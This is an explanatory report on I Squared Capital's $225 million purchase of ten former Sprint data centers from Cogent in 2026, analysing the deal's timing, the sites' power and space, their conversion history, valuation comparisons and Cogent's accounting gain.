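# I Squared Capital's $225 million purchase of ten Cogent data centers

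## What was agreed, and when

In May 2026 the infrastructure investor I Squared Capital agreed to buy ten US data centers from Cogent Fiber, a subsidiary of the internet service provider Cogent Communications, for $225 million in cash. The sale closed on June 29, 2026. I Squared bought the data centers to start a new company, which it launched in August as Saragon. It committed up to $1 billion to build Saragon around AI inference, which means running trained AI models to answer requests.

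I Squared Capital is a Miami firm with about $60 billion in assets, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cogent Communications to Sell 10 Data Centers to I Squared Capital* (2026). A month before the Cogent deal, it had agreed to take a majority stake in Elea, a large Brazilian data center operator, as Biswas (2026) reported for Reuters. The buyer named in the contract is ISQ Citadel Aggregator, L.P., a partnership that belongs to I Squared's fourth global fund and had done no other business.

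Cogent Communications, based in Washington, D.C., sells internet access and private network links to businesses that move a lot of data. It had revenue of $235.6 million in the second quarter of 2026 and ended the quarter with 1,682 employees, according to its *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The seller was its subsidiary Cogent Fiber, which owned the ten buildings. They had come to the group with the old Sprint network. Cogent Communications guaranteed some of Cogent Fiber's obligations to the buyer.

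### From letter of intent to closing

The two firms had been in contact since at least February 20, 2026, the date of a confidentiality agreement between them. On May 4, when Cogent discussed its first-quarter results with investors, it still had only a letter of intent, a preliminary and non-binding agreement on terms. MarketBeat, in its summary of that call, noted that an 8-K would follow once Cogent had a binding agreement and a deposit. (An 8-K is the form on which a listed American company reports an important event to the securities regulator.)

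Cogent Fiber and the I Squared partnership signed the contract on Friday, May 22. The contract, published with Cogent Communications' *Form 8-K* (2026), gave the buyer until Sunday, May 24 to inspect the property and, if it chose, back out. Two days is very little time to inspect ten buildings in eight states, so I Squared presumably did most of its inspection before signing. Both companies announced the deal on Tuesday, May 26, the first business day after the deadline.

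Closing then depended on antitrust clearance. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a large acquisition in the United States must notify the federal authorities and wait, normally for thirty days, before completing it. Cogent told investors to expect closing on June 12 or at the end of that waiting period, whichever came later. June 12 was fourteen business days after the inspection deadline, the interval the contract required. If the deal had still been open on November 18, either side could have terminated the agreement, within limits.

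I Squared's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, gave a less specific date in *Kirkland Represents I Squared Capital on Launch of U.S. AI Inference*, where it expected the sale to close in the third quarter of 2026. Cogent Communications' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that the sale closed on June 29. That was 38 days after signing and two days before the third quarter began.

Some early coverage described the sale as complete about a month too soon. Biswas wrote on May 26 that I Squared "has bought" the facilities, and Quartr's *TD Cowen's 54th Annual Technology, Media & Telecom Conference summary* (2026), which covers Cogent's appearance before investors a day later, reports that the company had "recently sold" them. Broadband Breakfast correctly reported on May 27 that Cogent had agreed to sell.

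Phoenix Business Journal's *Phoenix data center firm raises $1B to repurpose older facilities* (2026) cites county records for a July purchase of the Phoenix building. But Cogent reported all ten sites sold on June 29, and the contract required them to close together, apart from any that the buyer dropped over damage, seizure by the state or an uninsurable title defect. July is therefore more likely to be when the county recorded the deed than when the sale closed.

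### The ten sites and the headline figures

The contract lists the sites by street address. The right-hand column below follows the list of nine markets in *$1B Capital Commitment Launches Phoenix-Based Data Center Firm*, an account of Saragon's launch.

| Site | Address | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 1530 E. Roeser Road | Phoenix |
| Anaheim, California | 1750 W. Penhall Way | Los Angeles |
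| Burbank, California | 100 S. Flower Street | Los Angeles |
| Stockton, California | 3807 Coronado Avenue | Stockton |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 1190 Allene Avenue SW | Atlanta |
| Chicago, Illinois | 4200 West 40th Street | Chicago |
| Elkridge, Maryland | 6050 Race Road | Baltimore |
| Kansas City, Missouri | 101 Holmes Street | Kansas City |
| Nashville, Tennessee | 338 Woodycrest Avenue | Nashville |
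| Houston, Texas | 8902 Point Six Circle | Houston |

I Squared counts nine markets for the ten data centers because it groups Anaheim and Burbank together as Los Angeles. Cogent lists Anaheim as a separate market, Orange County.

I Squared says the portfolio has about 53 megawatts of power and 259,000 square feet of colocation space, an area of about four and a half American football fields. Colocation customers rent space, power and cooling for their own computers in someone else's data center. Small, or retail, customers rent a single cabinet (a steel frame roughly two feet wide and seven feet tall), while large, or wholesale, customers rent a room or a whole building.

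That figure can hardly be the floor area of the buildings. The Phoenix building alone measures 183,715 square feet, according to Phoenix Business Journal, which would leave an average of about 8,400 square feet for each of the other nine. I Squared more likely counts only the rooms fitted out, or meant, for customers' equipment, excluding offices, plant rooms and empty space.

I Squared puts the data centers' "installed power capacity" at 53 megawatts but does not define the term. Broadband Breakfast equates that with the needs of roughly 40,000 homes, or about 1.3 kilowatts per home.

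I Squared's launch page gives the data centers' power as 53 megawatts but does not make clear whether this is inbound power or critical IT load. Inbound power is all the electricity a site can draw at one time, including what the cooling uses. Critical IT load is the part left for the computers after cooling and electrical losses. Anyone comparing these data centers with others would need to know which measure the figure refers to.

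Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. A perfect PUE would be 1.0. At an illustrative PUE of 1.5, every 100 watts of computing needs another 50 watts for everything else. If the 53 megawatts were inbound power, about 35 megawatts would reach the computers at that PUE.

The sites are small compared with new developments, but they were large for Cogent. They average 5.3 megawatts of installed power. Saragon's chief executive, Steve Orlando, told Phoenix Business Journal that many of the large developments in Arizona are 50 megawatts or more. A 50-megawatt project has about as much power as all ten sites combined. The 172 data centers that Cogent still operated at the end of June had 155 megawatts in total, an average of less than one megawatt each.

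### What changed hands

I Squared bought the land and buildings at all ten sites in fee simple, the fullest form of ownership in American property law, so it has no landlord. The purchase also included the equipment used mainly to run the sites, transferable permits, warranties, building plans, and contracts with existing customers. Revenue from those customers belonged to I Squared from the day of closing.

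The customer contracts that passed to I Squared cover colocation, power and cross-connects. A cross-connect is a cable inside the building that links one customer's equipment to another's or to a network operator's. The general term for such links is interconnection. An internet exchange links many networks through a shared switch, to which each network runs a single cable. Ten networks would need 45 cables to connect directly to one another, but only ten to connect through an exchange. Saragon advertises "proximity to local internet exchanges" in its launch announcement, which is a weaker claim than having an exchange in the building.

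Under the contract, Cogent kept its network and a perpetual easement, a permanent right to use another owner's property for a particular purpose, which lets it keep running, repairing and upgrading its existing fiber on the sites. It needs the new owner's consent to materially expand the space the fiber takes up or to let outsiders use the easement. The two sides also signed an agreement on colocation space and services in the buildings, and another on services during the handover. Cogent left the terms of both agreements out of the public filing, along with the split of the $225 million among the ten sites.

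No staff moved with the buildings. Cogent Fiber stated in the contract that neither it nor its affiliates had employees operating or maintaining the property, and the buyer took on no duty to hire anyone. The buyer received a license to use the Cogent name for up to six months while phasing it out.

I Squared took the property "as is", "where is" and "with all faults". Cogent Fiber gave warranties it could be sued over, covering customer contracts, taxes, permits and pollution, among other things. None of them concerns electrical capacity, and the contract expressly disclaims any further warranty about utilities. The 53-megawatt figure featured in descriptions of the deal comes from the companies' publicity, and the seller did not guarantee it. The buyer could check the figure, though, because the contract entitled it to see the utilities' tariffs, studies and letters on power supply, and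 a year of electricity bills.

### The wording of the $1 billion commitment

I Squared intended the ten buildings to be a platform, which is investors' term for an operating company that starts with a first purchase and grows through further spending and acquisitions. It attributed the plan to a shift in AI computing from training to inference. Training builds an AI model and can occupy thousands of chips for weeks while no customer waits for the result. Inference is the computing needed each time someone puts a question to the finished model, usually while that person waits. To keep up with an ordinary reader, the system has to produce about four words a second. Speaking for the buyer in the announcement, I Squared co-founder Gautam Bhandari argued that as AI moves toward inference, demand for facilities like these "will only grow".

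Kirkland & Ellis wrote in May that I Squared had committed "up to $1 billion" to build the platform through "targeted capital investment ...". I Squared Capital's own page on the August launch, *Launching Saragon, a U.S. Data Center Platform for AI Inference*, also includes the words "up to". This wording sets a ceiling but does not oblige I Squared to spend the whole sum, or to spend any of it by a given date.

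Several accounts omitted the "up to" from I Squared's commitment of up to $1 billion. The headline of Kirkland's own notice refers to a "$1 Billion Commitment". Broadband Breakfast wrote that I Squared "plans to invest $1 billion", and w.media's *Saragon launches U.S. data center platform with US$ 1 billion capital backing* (2026) also left out "up to". Phoenix Business Journal's headline describes the new company as raising $1 billion, although the article includes "up to" and makes clear that the money is a commitment from the company's owner.

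Biswas made the strongest claim, describing "a further $1 billion" for upgrades, expansions and acquisitions, which implies a total of $1.225 billion including the purchase price. I Squared may intend that, and the phrase "additional acquisitions" slightly supports this reading, since it refers to spending after the first purchase. But neither I Squared's launch page nor Kirkland's notice makes clear whether the $225 million is part of the $1 billion, and the sale contract covers only the purchase. If the purchase price is included, at most $775 million remains for everything else.

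## How Sprint's network buildings became data centers for sale

Cogent had owned the ten buildings for a little over three years when it sold them. They came with the long-distance network of Sprint, once one of the largest American telephone companies. Cogent bought that network from the mobile operator T-Mobile on May 1, 2023, for $1.

T-Mobile had acquired the network in 2020 through its $26 billion merger with Sprint. It had little use for the network and expected to take a $1 billion charge on the sale, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cogent to convert 45 Sprint switch sites into colo data centers* (2023). Cogent's chief executive, Dave Schaeffer, explained the price to investors in Cogent Communications' *CCOI Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023). He said the network was almost empty and T-Mobile was paying taxes on buildings it did not need. The network came with customers, mostly large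 companies, whose services lost about $300 million a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, plus $30 million in capital spending. At Cogent's request, the accounting firm KPMG valued the physical network alone at about $1 billion.

Because of those losses, T-Mobile paid Cogent to take the business. Formally, it agreed to buy $700 million of internet transit, which means carrying a network's traffic to and from the rest of the internet. T-Mobile would pay $350 million in equal monthly installments during the first year, or $29.2 million a month, and another $350 million over the following 42 months, or $8.3 million a month, ending in November 2027 (Cogent Communications, 2025). T-Mobile also owes at least $28 million toward leases that Cogent took over, payable from December 2027 to March 2028, Cogent's finance chief told investors (*CCOI Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025).

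Cogent first planned to book the $700 million as revenue. After talking to its auditors and the securities regulator, it treated the money as part of the acquisition instead, which describes it more accurately. Cogent itself paid about $14 million for working capital, net of the cash that came with the business.

### Telephone buildings with large power supplies

Cogent's purchase gave it outright ownership of 482 technical buildings with 1.6 million square feet of space. Sprint had built the network in the 1980s and early 1990s to carry long-distance telephone calls. A local telephone company handed a call to Sprint at a building with a tandem switch, which connects other switches rather than individual telephones. Sprint carried the call over its own fiber to a similar building near the destination, and another local company delivered it. Many of the smaller buildings presumably held equipment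 that boosted the signal along the way.

Telephone switches had to run day and night, even through a power cut. Like a data center, a large switch site therefore needed a strong grid connection, batteries, generators, and cooling. By Schaeffer's account, the switches had been out of use for at least a decade by 2023. The floors were still filled with 22,500 racks of unused equipment, but the power connections were also still in place.

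Together the 482 buildings could draw 230 megawatts. The 45 largest had 160 megawatts of that capacity, or about 3.6 megawatts each, while the other 437 averaged 160 kilowatts.

In August 2024, Schaeffer told investors that the Sprint buildings "were not built as data centers, they were built as telephone central offices," according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cogent converts more than 30 Sprint switch sites to colo data centers* (2024). Lightwave's report on the sale to I Squared, *Cogent wraps sale of 10 former Sprint Wireline data centers*, instead describes all ten sites as "purpose-built data centers".

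### When the plan changed

At a JPMorgan event in May 2026, Schaeffer said Cogent had originally planned to invest no capital in the 482 buildings, according to MarketBeat's summary. He said that about 18 months after the acquisition, the company concluded that existing power capacity had become scarce and announced that it would convert 125 of the buildings into data centers.

What he said at the time doesn't quite match this account. In August 2023, three months after the purchase, he was already telling investors that Cogent would convert the 45 largest buildings and had finished one. He did say that this would not take additional capital. Each building typically had three or four separate data halls. Cogent would use one for retail colocation and sell or lease the others to data center operators, AI companies or hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. He thought this might bring in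 $30 million or $40 million a year that was not yet in Cogent's forecasts.

By November 2024, 18 months after the acquisition, he was describing a more modest original plan. In Data Center Dynamics' *Cogent converts nine more Sprint switch sites to colocation data centers* (2024), he recalled that Cogent had planned to fit out about 10,000 square feet and one megawatt per site, while the remaining space and power "was going to sit fallow". He may have been thinking of the business case Cogent drew up before it closed the purchase, which assumed only $15 million to $20 million a year from colocation in the Sprint buildings, about the same share of revenue as in Cogent's older business.

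The pace of the conversions clearly changed in 2024, and so did their cost. Cogent had converted 34 of the larger buildings by August and 43 by November. It told investors it had accelerated the work because of a "very high level of demand" for available power. Cogent had therefore finished most of the larger conversions by the time that, according to Schaeffer's later account, it decided to make them. It had also finished 49 of an eventual 87 smaller conversions by the end of September 2024, according to its quarterly figures. At best, the 18-month story describes when Cogent widened a program that was already under way.

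The reason he gave for the shortage, the training of AI models, is plausible. Training had sharply increased demand for data center power, and a building with a working grid connection could save a tenant from waiting for a new connection. I Squared later justified its purchase by the growth of inference, but early in 2025 Schaeffer still had little evidence that inference was driving demand for colocation. He said in Data Center Dynamics' *Cogent adds 55 Edge data centers to portfolio from former Sprint network* that he hoped it would, but most of Cogent's retail colocation customers were small businesses.

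The work cost about $100 million, twice the roughly $50 million that Data Center Dynamics had reported for the original 45 sites. About $30 million of it went into the ten buildings that I Squared bought. Cogent does not itemize the total in its quarterly results, but a figure of roughly that size is plausible. Its capital spending was about $220 million in the twelve months from July 2024, the period in which Schaeffer later said the conversions took place, compared with the roughly $100 million a year he considered normal. Some of the excess went toward integrating the Sprint network.

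The number of conversions is also somewhat uncertain. Schaeffer has repeatedly said 125, but Cogent Communications' *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026) lists 52 full-size data centers and 87 small "edge" data centers converted from Sprint sites, for a total of 139. The difference hardly matters for the ten buildings, which are all full-size.

### What conversion involved

The buildings had been effectively dormant for close to a decade, so a utility might have promised their unused electrical capacity to somebody else. Schaeffer told investors that, before spending any money, Cogent had each utility confirm that the power would be available.

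Cogent then removed old switches and racks and moved the network equipment it still needed into a small cage in one corner. Cogent called this "Pop in the corner", after the industry's abbreviation for a point of presence, the place where a network connects to its customers and to other networks. In *Cogent at Morgan Stanley Conference* (2025), Schaeffer said that Cogent at first considered clearing only enough space for a small retail data center, but later emptied entire buildings.

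Telephone equipment runs on direct current at minus 48 volts. Batteries also supply direct current, so a telephone site can connect them straight to its equipment and keep it running without interruption when the grid fails. Most servers run on alternating current, the kind that comes out of a wall socket. Schaeffer's solution in 2023 was to install inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. He called this a "relatively modest capital expense".

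The later work went further. Cogent's annual report lists new or upgraded uninterruptible power supplies (batteries that carry the load until the generators start), backup generators, cooling and fire suppression, as well as structural changes. Cogent also tested the existing generators and batteries and upgraded the security around the sites.

Finally, the buildings needed better network connections. Sprint had linked them to its own long-distance network and to local telephone companies, through interfaces that were no longer very useful. Cogent connected them to its fiber in the surrounding cities. Without those connections, a colocation customer would have had power and space but no good way to reach anyone outside the building.

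Cogent did not do all of this work at every building. Its edge data centers still run on direct current, according to the annual report. A typical one holds about 40 racks and has around 350 kilowatts of power, less than a tenth of the average for the ten sites that I Squared bought. The average conversion cost of $800,000 ($100 million over 125 buildings) is therefore a poor guide to the cost of any one site. The ten sites took about $3 million each to convert, and the rest about $600,000.

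### Why Cogent did not keep them

Cogent is an internet company that owns many data centers. Schaeffer said at a TD Cowen conference that space and power brought in about 3% of its revenue in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Cogent Communications Sees Data Center Sale Easing Debt Fears, Reviving Capital Returns*. The share was about the same before the Sprint purchase. In many buildings, Cogent uses only a small part of the space, for network equipment or a sales office, and it can keep using that space as a tenant after a sale.

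Three percent of revenue is a little under $30 million a year. Cogent had 213 megawatts of inbound power across its data centers, so it was earning roughly $135,000 a year per megawatt. In March 2025 it was offering to lease large sites for $1 million per megawatt, presumably per year, with the tenant paying the taxes, insurance and maintenance. Cogent may never have obtained that asking price, but even half of it would have been several times what the company was making per megawatt from its own customers.

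The main problem was empty space. Cogent had added a lot of capacity quickly, and in early 2025 Schaeffer thought it would probably take a couple of years to get back to 30% occupancy. Cogent left some of the space empty deliberately. It hesitated to put small customers into a building it hoped to sell whole, because two or three rented cabinets could be an obstacle for a buyer who wanted all of it.

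The term "non-core" partly reflects Cogent's position as the seller. In 2023 Schaeffer had described colocation in the Sprint buildings as part of a new growth business. The company's annual report for 2025 lists expanding the data center footprint as a strategic aim, but also includes the plan to sell or lease 24 sites. Cogent was content to stay in the business on a small scale, but it did not want to fill the largest buildings itself, and it needed money to reduce its debt.

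### Twenty-four sites and a failed sale

Cogent picked the large buildings that had much more power than it expected to use. In November 2024 it judged 21 sites, with 88 megawatts, suitable for wholesale customers. The list grew to 23 by March 2025 and later to 24.

Schaeffer gave the power of the 24 sites in two parts at the TD Cowen conference. He also distinguished inbound power from critical IT load, and his distinction shows that the 53 megawatts in the deal's publicity are inbound power, of which about 37 megawatts can reach the computers. The figures below for Cogent's other 161 sites were calculated by subtracting the figures for the 24 sites from Cogent's totals of 185 data centers and 213 megawatts.

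| Sites | Number | Inbound power (MW) | Critical IT load (MW, approximate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sold to I Squared | 10 | 53 | 37 |
| Still on offer in May 2026 | 14 | 56 | 40 |
| All sites offered | 24 | 109 | 77 |
| Cogent's other data centers | 161 | 104 | not given |

The 24 sites made up 13% of Cogent's data centers and had 51% of the power. Oddly, Schaeffer had already given a total of 109 megawatts in March 2025, when the list had only 23 sites, and he called that power surplus to Cogent's own needs. Either he was using "surplus" loosely or later revisions happened to cancel each other out.

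Cogent's quarterly totals support the 53-megawatt figure. According to Lightwave, the company had 185 data centers with about 211 megawatts at the end of March 2026 and 172 with 155 megawatts three months later. The sale to I Squared accounts for ten of the 13 sites and 53 of the 56 megawatts in that drop.

Finding a buyer took far longer than Cogent expected. By March 2025, it had approached more than 140 possible buyers and tenants and was in discussions with about 50. Schaeffer hoped to call for offers within a month or so. The asking price to buy a site outright was $10 million per megawatt, or about $1.1 billion for the whole list. By August, Cogent had received six letters of intent, according to *Cogent at TD Cowen Summit* (2025), but had sold none of the sites.

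In October 2025 Cogent signed a non-binding letter of intent to sell two of the larger sites, with their land, for $144 million in cash. The following month Schaeffer told investors that the buyer, which he did not name, had shown it could complete the purchase. He declined to give the price per megawatt because he feared it would set a ceiling in his other negotiations. The buyer's consultants were still inspecting the buildings and confirming with the utilities that the power was available, which Schaeffer thought was probably their most important check.

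The sale fell through. Cogent Communications told investors in February 2026 that the price had stayed the same but the buyer now wanted Cogent to finance part of it, in effect lending the buyer some of the purchase price. Cogent would have received less cash at closing and carried the risk that the buyer failed to pay the rest. Cogent was selling the buildings to reduce its debt, so this was a poor bargain, and it refused. This is only Cogent's account, and the buyer may have had other reasons for wanting to put down less money.

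Cogent reported the end of the $144 million deal in its annual report, filed on February 20, 2026, and put the two sites back on the market. Its confidentiality agreement with I Squared is dated the same day. I Squared signed the purchase contract 91 days later, consistent with Schaeffer's statement that it spent roughly 90 days on its checks.

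## What the price bought

Buyers of data centers usually compare prices by the megawatt, because a building's power supply limits how many computers it can run. I Squared paid about $4.2 million per megawatt of inbound power, or $6.1 million per megawatt of critical IT load.

| Measure | Quantity | Price per unit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Site | 10 | $22.5 million |
| Colocation space | 259,000 sq ft | $870 |
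| Inbound power | 53 MW | $4.2 million |
| Critical IT load | about 37 MW | $6.1 million |

Schaeffer attributed the gap between the two power figures to a PUE of about 1.5, according to MarketBeat. Dividing 53 by 37 gives 1.43, a difference that rounding could explain. At a PUE of exactly 1.5, each megawatt of critical load would have cost $6.4 million. PUE also changes with the weather, since cooling takes more power on a summer afternoon in Phoenix or Houston than in January. If the 37 megawatts reflects a yearly average, the sites can support somewhat less computing on the hottest days.

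All of these prices are far below what Cogent had hoped for. At the $10 million per megawatt it was asking in March 2025, the ten sites would have cost $530 million, and I Squared paid 42% of that.

### The Phoenix record

The price averaged $22.5 million per site but may have varied widely between sites. The full split is not public. Phoenix Business Journal, citing Maricopa County records, reported that the Phoenix building, which Saragon has chosen as its headquarters, sold for $8.3 million. That is 37% of the average, or $45 per square foot of the whole building.

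The Phoenix site may have little power. At the portfolio's average price per megawatt, $8.3 million would buy about two megawatts of inbound capacity. The building could be a large, mostly empty telephone site whose floor space adds little to its value as a data center.

The county figure may also leave out part of what I Squared paid for the site. Cogent Communications said the $225 million covered "certain personal property and customer contracts" as well as the facilities. Personal property legally means things other than land and buildings. Depending on how the two sides classified them, it could include generators, batteries and cooling units, which make up much of a data center's value. Buyers often have a tax reason to assign more of the price to equipment, because they can usually write it off faster than a building.

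The record therefore can't establish what I Squared paid for Phoenix as a working data center. Multiplying the $8.3 million by ten also wouldn't give a sound estimate of what the portfolio's real estate was worth. If $8.3 million was the full price for Phoenix, the other nine sites cost an average of about $24 million.

### Against the cost of building

A new data center in the United States or Canada costs between $8.9 million and $23.3 million per megawatt, excluding AI chips, according to a 2026 survey by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, reported in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Developers normally quote such costs per megawatt of critical IT load. On that basis, I Squared paid $6.1 million per megawatt, about two-thirds of the lowest cost in the survey and about a quarter of the highest.

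Other estimates fall inside that range. According to *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, the property firm JLL forecast an average of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026 for the building and its basic infrastructure. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) gives an average of $14 million to $16 million for the most demanding projects, such as those designed for high-density equipment.

The bottom of the range is probably too low a benchmark for several of the ten sites. Chicago and Los Angeles, where I Squared counts three of its sites, are among the five or six most expensive places to build. Houston is an exception, since Texas is among the cheapest. Small projects also tend to cost more per megawatt, because a developer has to pay for planning, a grid connection and a security system even for a small building. Ten new data centers averaging 3.7 megawatts of critical load would probably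 cost more than one of 37 megawatts.

But a new building comes with new equipment and a design suited to current hardware. I Squared bought old buildings with only about $30 million of recent work in them. It is fairer to compare the cost of a new data center with the purchase price of an old one plus the cost of any work it still needs.

At $8.9 million per megawatt, the cheapest rate for new construction, 37 megawatts of critical load would cost $329 million to build. I Squared could therefore spend $104 million on improvements, or $2.8 million per megawatt, before its total cost reached that amount. At JLL's average rate, it could spend $193 million, or $5.2 million per megawatt. Refitting a building for dense AI hardware could use up much of that margin.

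Land accounts for only 7% of the cost of a typical new project in the Cushman & Wakefield survey, the structure and site work for 17%, and power infrastructure for 21%. Contingencies, the money a developer sets aside for surprises, account for 16%. I Squared needs a smaller reserve for construction risk, but it bought the buildings "with all faults", so it also needs a reserve for hidden defects.

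The purchase also saved time, which these figures don't include. A generator takes 60 to 100 weeks to arrive, and a common type of transformer takes 68 to 113. All 53 megawatts at the ten sites already have generator backup, according to Schaeffer. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) describes the prices of land with and without power as "diverging sharply". Cogent accepted less than half its asking price even though its buildings had grid connections and construction costs rose by 21% between late 2024 and the 2026 survey.

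### Against other purchases

In October 2025 Centersquare, a colocation company owned by the investment firm Brookfield, bought ten data centers in the United States and Canada. The deal gave them an enterprise value of $1 billion, according to Simpson Thacher's *Brookfield's Centersquare Acquires 10 Data Centers in North America* (2025). Enterprise value is the value of a business including its debt, less its cash. The ten sites averaged $100 million each, more than four times the average I Squared paid.

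Both purchases covered ten sites, but they have little else in common. Simpson Thacher, Centersquare's law firm, gives no figure for power, so Centersquare's price per megawatt is unknown. If Centersquare paid $4.2 million per megawatt, as I Squared did, its ten sites would have about 236 megawatts of inbound power, or nearly 24 megawatts each. They may be that large, but it seems more likely that Centersquare paid more per megawatt.

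Centersquare was already operating two of the ten data centers it bought, in Boston and Minneapolis, under long leases. Buying them ended its rent payments and removed the risk of losing the sites, which made them worth more to Centersquare than to an outsider. The other eight were colocation facilities, in cities including Dallas, Toronto and Nashville, and presumably had more paying customers than Cogent's recently converted telephone buildings.

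In July 2026, investors including the AI Infrastructure Partnership and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX completed a much larger deal, buying Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion. Telecompaper's *AIP, MGX and BlackRock's GIP complete Aligned Data Centers acquisition* puts Aligned at 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts. That comes to $6.2 million per megawatt, which at first glance seems almost the same as I Squared's price per megawatt of critical load.

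The match is a coincidence. Aligned's total includes capacity it has planned but not yet built, and a planned megawatt is worth much less than a working one. If only half the total were in operation, for example, the price would be $12.5 million per working megawatt, although some of that money would be for the planned capacity. The buyers also acquired a company with staff, customers and a record of building for large tenants. Its campuses average 125 megawatts, more than twice the power of all ten Cogent sites combined.

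Cogent's earlier negotiations may offer a better comparison. In the failed $144 million sale of two of the largest sites, the buyer wanted Cogent to finance more than half of the price, according to Oladimeji (2026). At I Squared's price per megawatt, $144 million would have bought 34 megawatts, an average of 17 per site. The largest site Cogent still had for sale in August, in Fort Worth, has 14. The price per megawatt in the failed deal was therefore probably higher, but a price that depends on a loan from the seller isn't directly comparable to one paid in cash.

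### How full the buildings are

The price is hard to judge mainly because neither company has disclosed the ten sites' revenue, their occupancy or how much of their power customers have reserved. Two buildings with the same power supply can have very different values if one is full of tenants on long contracts and the other is empty.

The publicity for the sale didn't make clear how much of the 53 megawatts was available to new customers. A heading advertised "immediate power availability", but the text gave the figure as installed capacity, which includes power that existing customers use or have reserved.

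The sites' running costs give a rough idea of how much power they used. Schaeffer told investors in August that the ten sites had cost about $7 million a year to run, according to Cogent Communications. The owner of a colocation site normally pays the electricity bill and charges customers for their share, so the $7 million presumably includes electricity. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, $7 million would buy an average of 10 megawatts over the year. Actual use would have been lower, because the money also had to cover costs such as property taxes and repairs. On these assumptions, the sites were using less than a fifth of their inbound capacity.

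Some of the unused four-fifths of the power may already have been sold, since customers often reserve more than they draw and a contract can hold capacity for equipment that hasn't arrived. But tenants are unlikely to have reserved most of it, so the heading about immediate availability was probably right for much of the power.

The sites' revenue was probably small too. At Cogent's average of around $135,000 per megawatt a year, the ten sites would have brought in about $7 million a year, roughly what they cost to run. The actual figure may have been lower, because Cogent kept space empty in buildings it hoped to sell, though one large tenant could have made it higher.

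On this estimate, I Squared paid more than 30 times the sites' annual revenue for a business that made little or no profit. The existing customers can account for only a small part of the price. I Squared was paying mainly for the power supply and the chance to find new tenants.

That chance could be valuable. The average asking rent for data center space had risen to about $195 per kilowatt per month by the end of 2025, according to CBRE figures in WCBM's *Data center market coming off record year amid demand from AI, more* (2026). At that rent, 37 megawatts would bring in about $87 million a year if fully leased, and the purchase price would equal 31 months' rent.

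I Squared could earn a 10% annual return by renting out about a third of the critical load. That return on $225 million is $22.5 million, and adding the $7 million in running costs brings the revenue needed to $29.5 million a year. The calculation leaves out the cost of improving the buildings and of the staff Saragon will have to hire, and it assumes that tenants pay for their own additional electricity.

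The rent is also optimistic for some sites, because CBRE's figure applies to the largest data center markets, which don't include Stockton or Kansas City. In those large markets, only 1.4% of capacity was vacant at the end of 2025. If Cogent's buildings were still mostly empty in such a tight market, tenants may have wanted something the buildings didn't offer. But Schaeffer gave another explanation in August, saying that Cogent had finished converting the buildings only a few quarters earlier.

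### What Cogent made on the sale

Cogent Communications (2026) reported with its second-quarter results that it received $224.2 million after the costs of the sale and recorded an accounting gain of $130.7 million. The gain is the net proceeds minus the sites' value in Cogent's books, so the ten sites must have had a book value of $93.5 million. That seems high for buildings from a network that Cogent bought for $1, even after $30 million of conversion work.

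Cogent bought Sprint's network as a business. Under American accounting rules, the buyer of a business generally records what it acquires at fair value, an estimate of what each asset would sell for on the day of the purchase, whatever the buyer paid. In its annual report for 2023, Cogent put the fair value of the assets at $1,868 million and of the liabilities at $1,069 million, a difference of $799 million. The seller also owed Cogent payments worth $607 million, net of what Cogent owed in return. Cogent therefore received about $1.4 billion in net value for $1, and it booked the whole amount as a "gain on bargain purchase".

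The assets included $966 million of property and equipment, including $369 million of optical fiber. Most of the rest was land, buildings and network equipment. Cogent valued these assets at what they would fetch in an orderly liquidation, in which the owner closes the business and sells them without undue haste. This method produces a lower value than one that assumes a healthy business will keep using the assets. It also depends heavily on judgment. In late 2023 Cogent cut the value of the property it owned by $86 million after revising its assumptions.

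The $93.5 million book value includes $30 million of conversion work. The remaining $63.5 million is roughly what was left of the ten sites' 2023 valuation after three years of depreciation. The accounting gain could mean that Cogent's accountants undervalued the sites in 2023, or that demand for power has raised their value since.

In cash terms, Cogent received $194 million more than it had spent converting the sites. The accounting gain is smaller because Cogent had already recorded part of the benefit in 2023. Neither figure includes the cost of running the sites for three years or the losses of the Sprint business Cogent acquired with them, so it would be wrong to say that Cogent turned $1 into $225 million.

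Cogent expected to keep nearly all of the money. For tax purposes, its original cost was $1 plus certain liabilities, so the taxable profit could be larger than the accounting gain. But Schaeffer said Cogent had about $140 million in tax losses from 2025 and large deductions for spending on its network. He expected Cogent to pay no federal tax in cash on the sale, though some states might treat it differently.

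### A bargain or a fair price?

The argument that I Squared got a bargain rests partly on Cogent's finances. Cogent had heavy debts, including $750 million of notes due in June 2027, and it suspended its dividend before the end of the year, according to Telecompaper's *Cogent suspends dividend as revenues fall over 4% in Q3*. It had also just lost another buyer, and I Squared could offer cash and a quick closing. I Squared paid less than the cost of the cheapest new data centers and got grid connections that a developer might wait years for.

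But Cogent had offered the sites to more than 140 possible buyers and tenants over more than a year. If they had been worth $10 million per megawatt, somebody would probably have outbid I Squared. The companies that turned them down could see the same power shortage as Cogent. Small sites also cost more per megawatt to staff and maintain, and the largest AI companies generally want far more capacity in one place.

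Cogent also wasn't desperate enough to take any offer. In August it held signed letters of intent from creditworthy buyers for four of the remaining 14 sites, but was refusing them because the prices were too low. By then it had I Squared's money and could better afford to wait. Even so, the new bidders knew what I Squared had paid and hadn't offered enough to satisfy Cogent.

The price looks broadly fair for mostly empty buildings that need more investment, perhaps with some discount for a quick cash sale. I Squared will have done very well if it can fill them without spending too much on improvements, but it took on the risk that it can't.

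The sale of the other 14 sites will provide the best check on the price I Squared paid. Schaeffer considers them comparable in quality to the ten that I Squared bought, and at the same price per megawatt their 56 megawatts would fetch about $238 million. Utilities have confirmed in writing that some of the 14 can get extra power, so a somewhat higher price for those sites wouldn't by itself show that I Squared got a bargain. Schaeffer said in August that waiting until early 2027 to sell more sites in North America might have tax benefits for Cogent.

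## What the sale did for Cogent's debt

Cogent sold the ten sites mainly to reduce its debt. At the end of June 2026, after receiving I Squared's payment, it still owed about $2.3 billion, roughly ten times the sale price.

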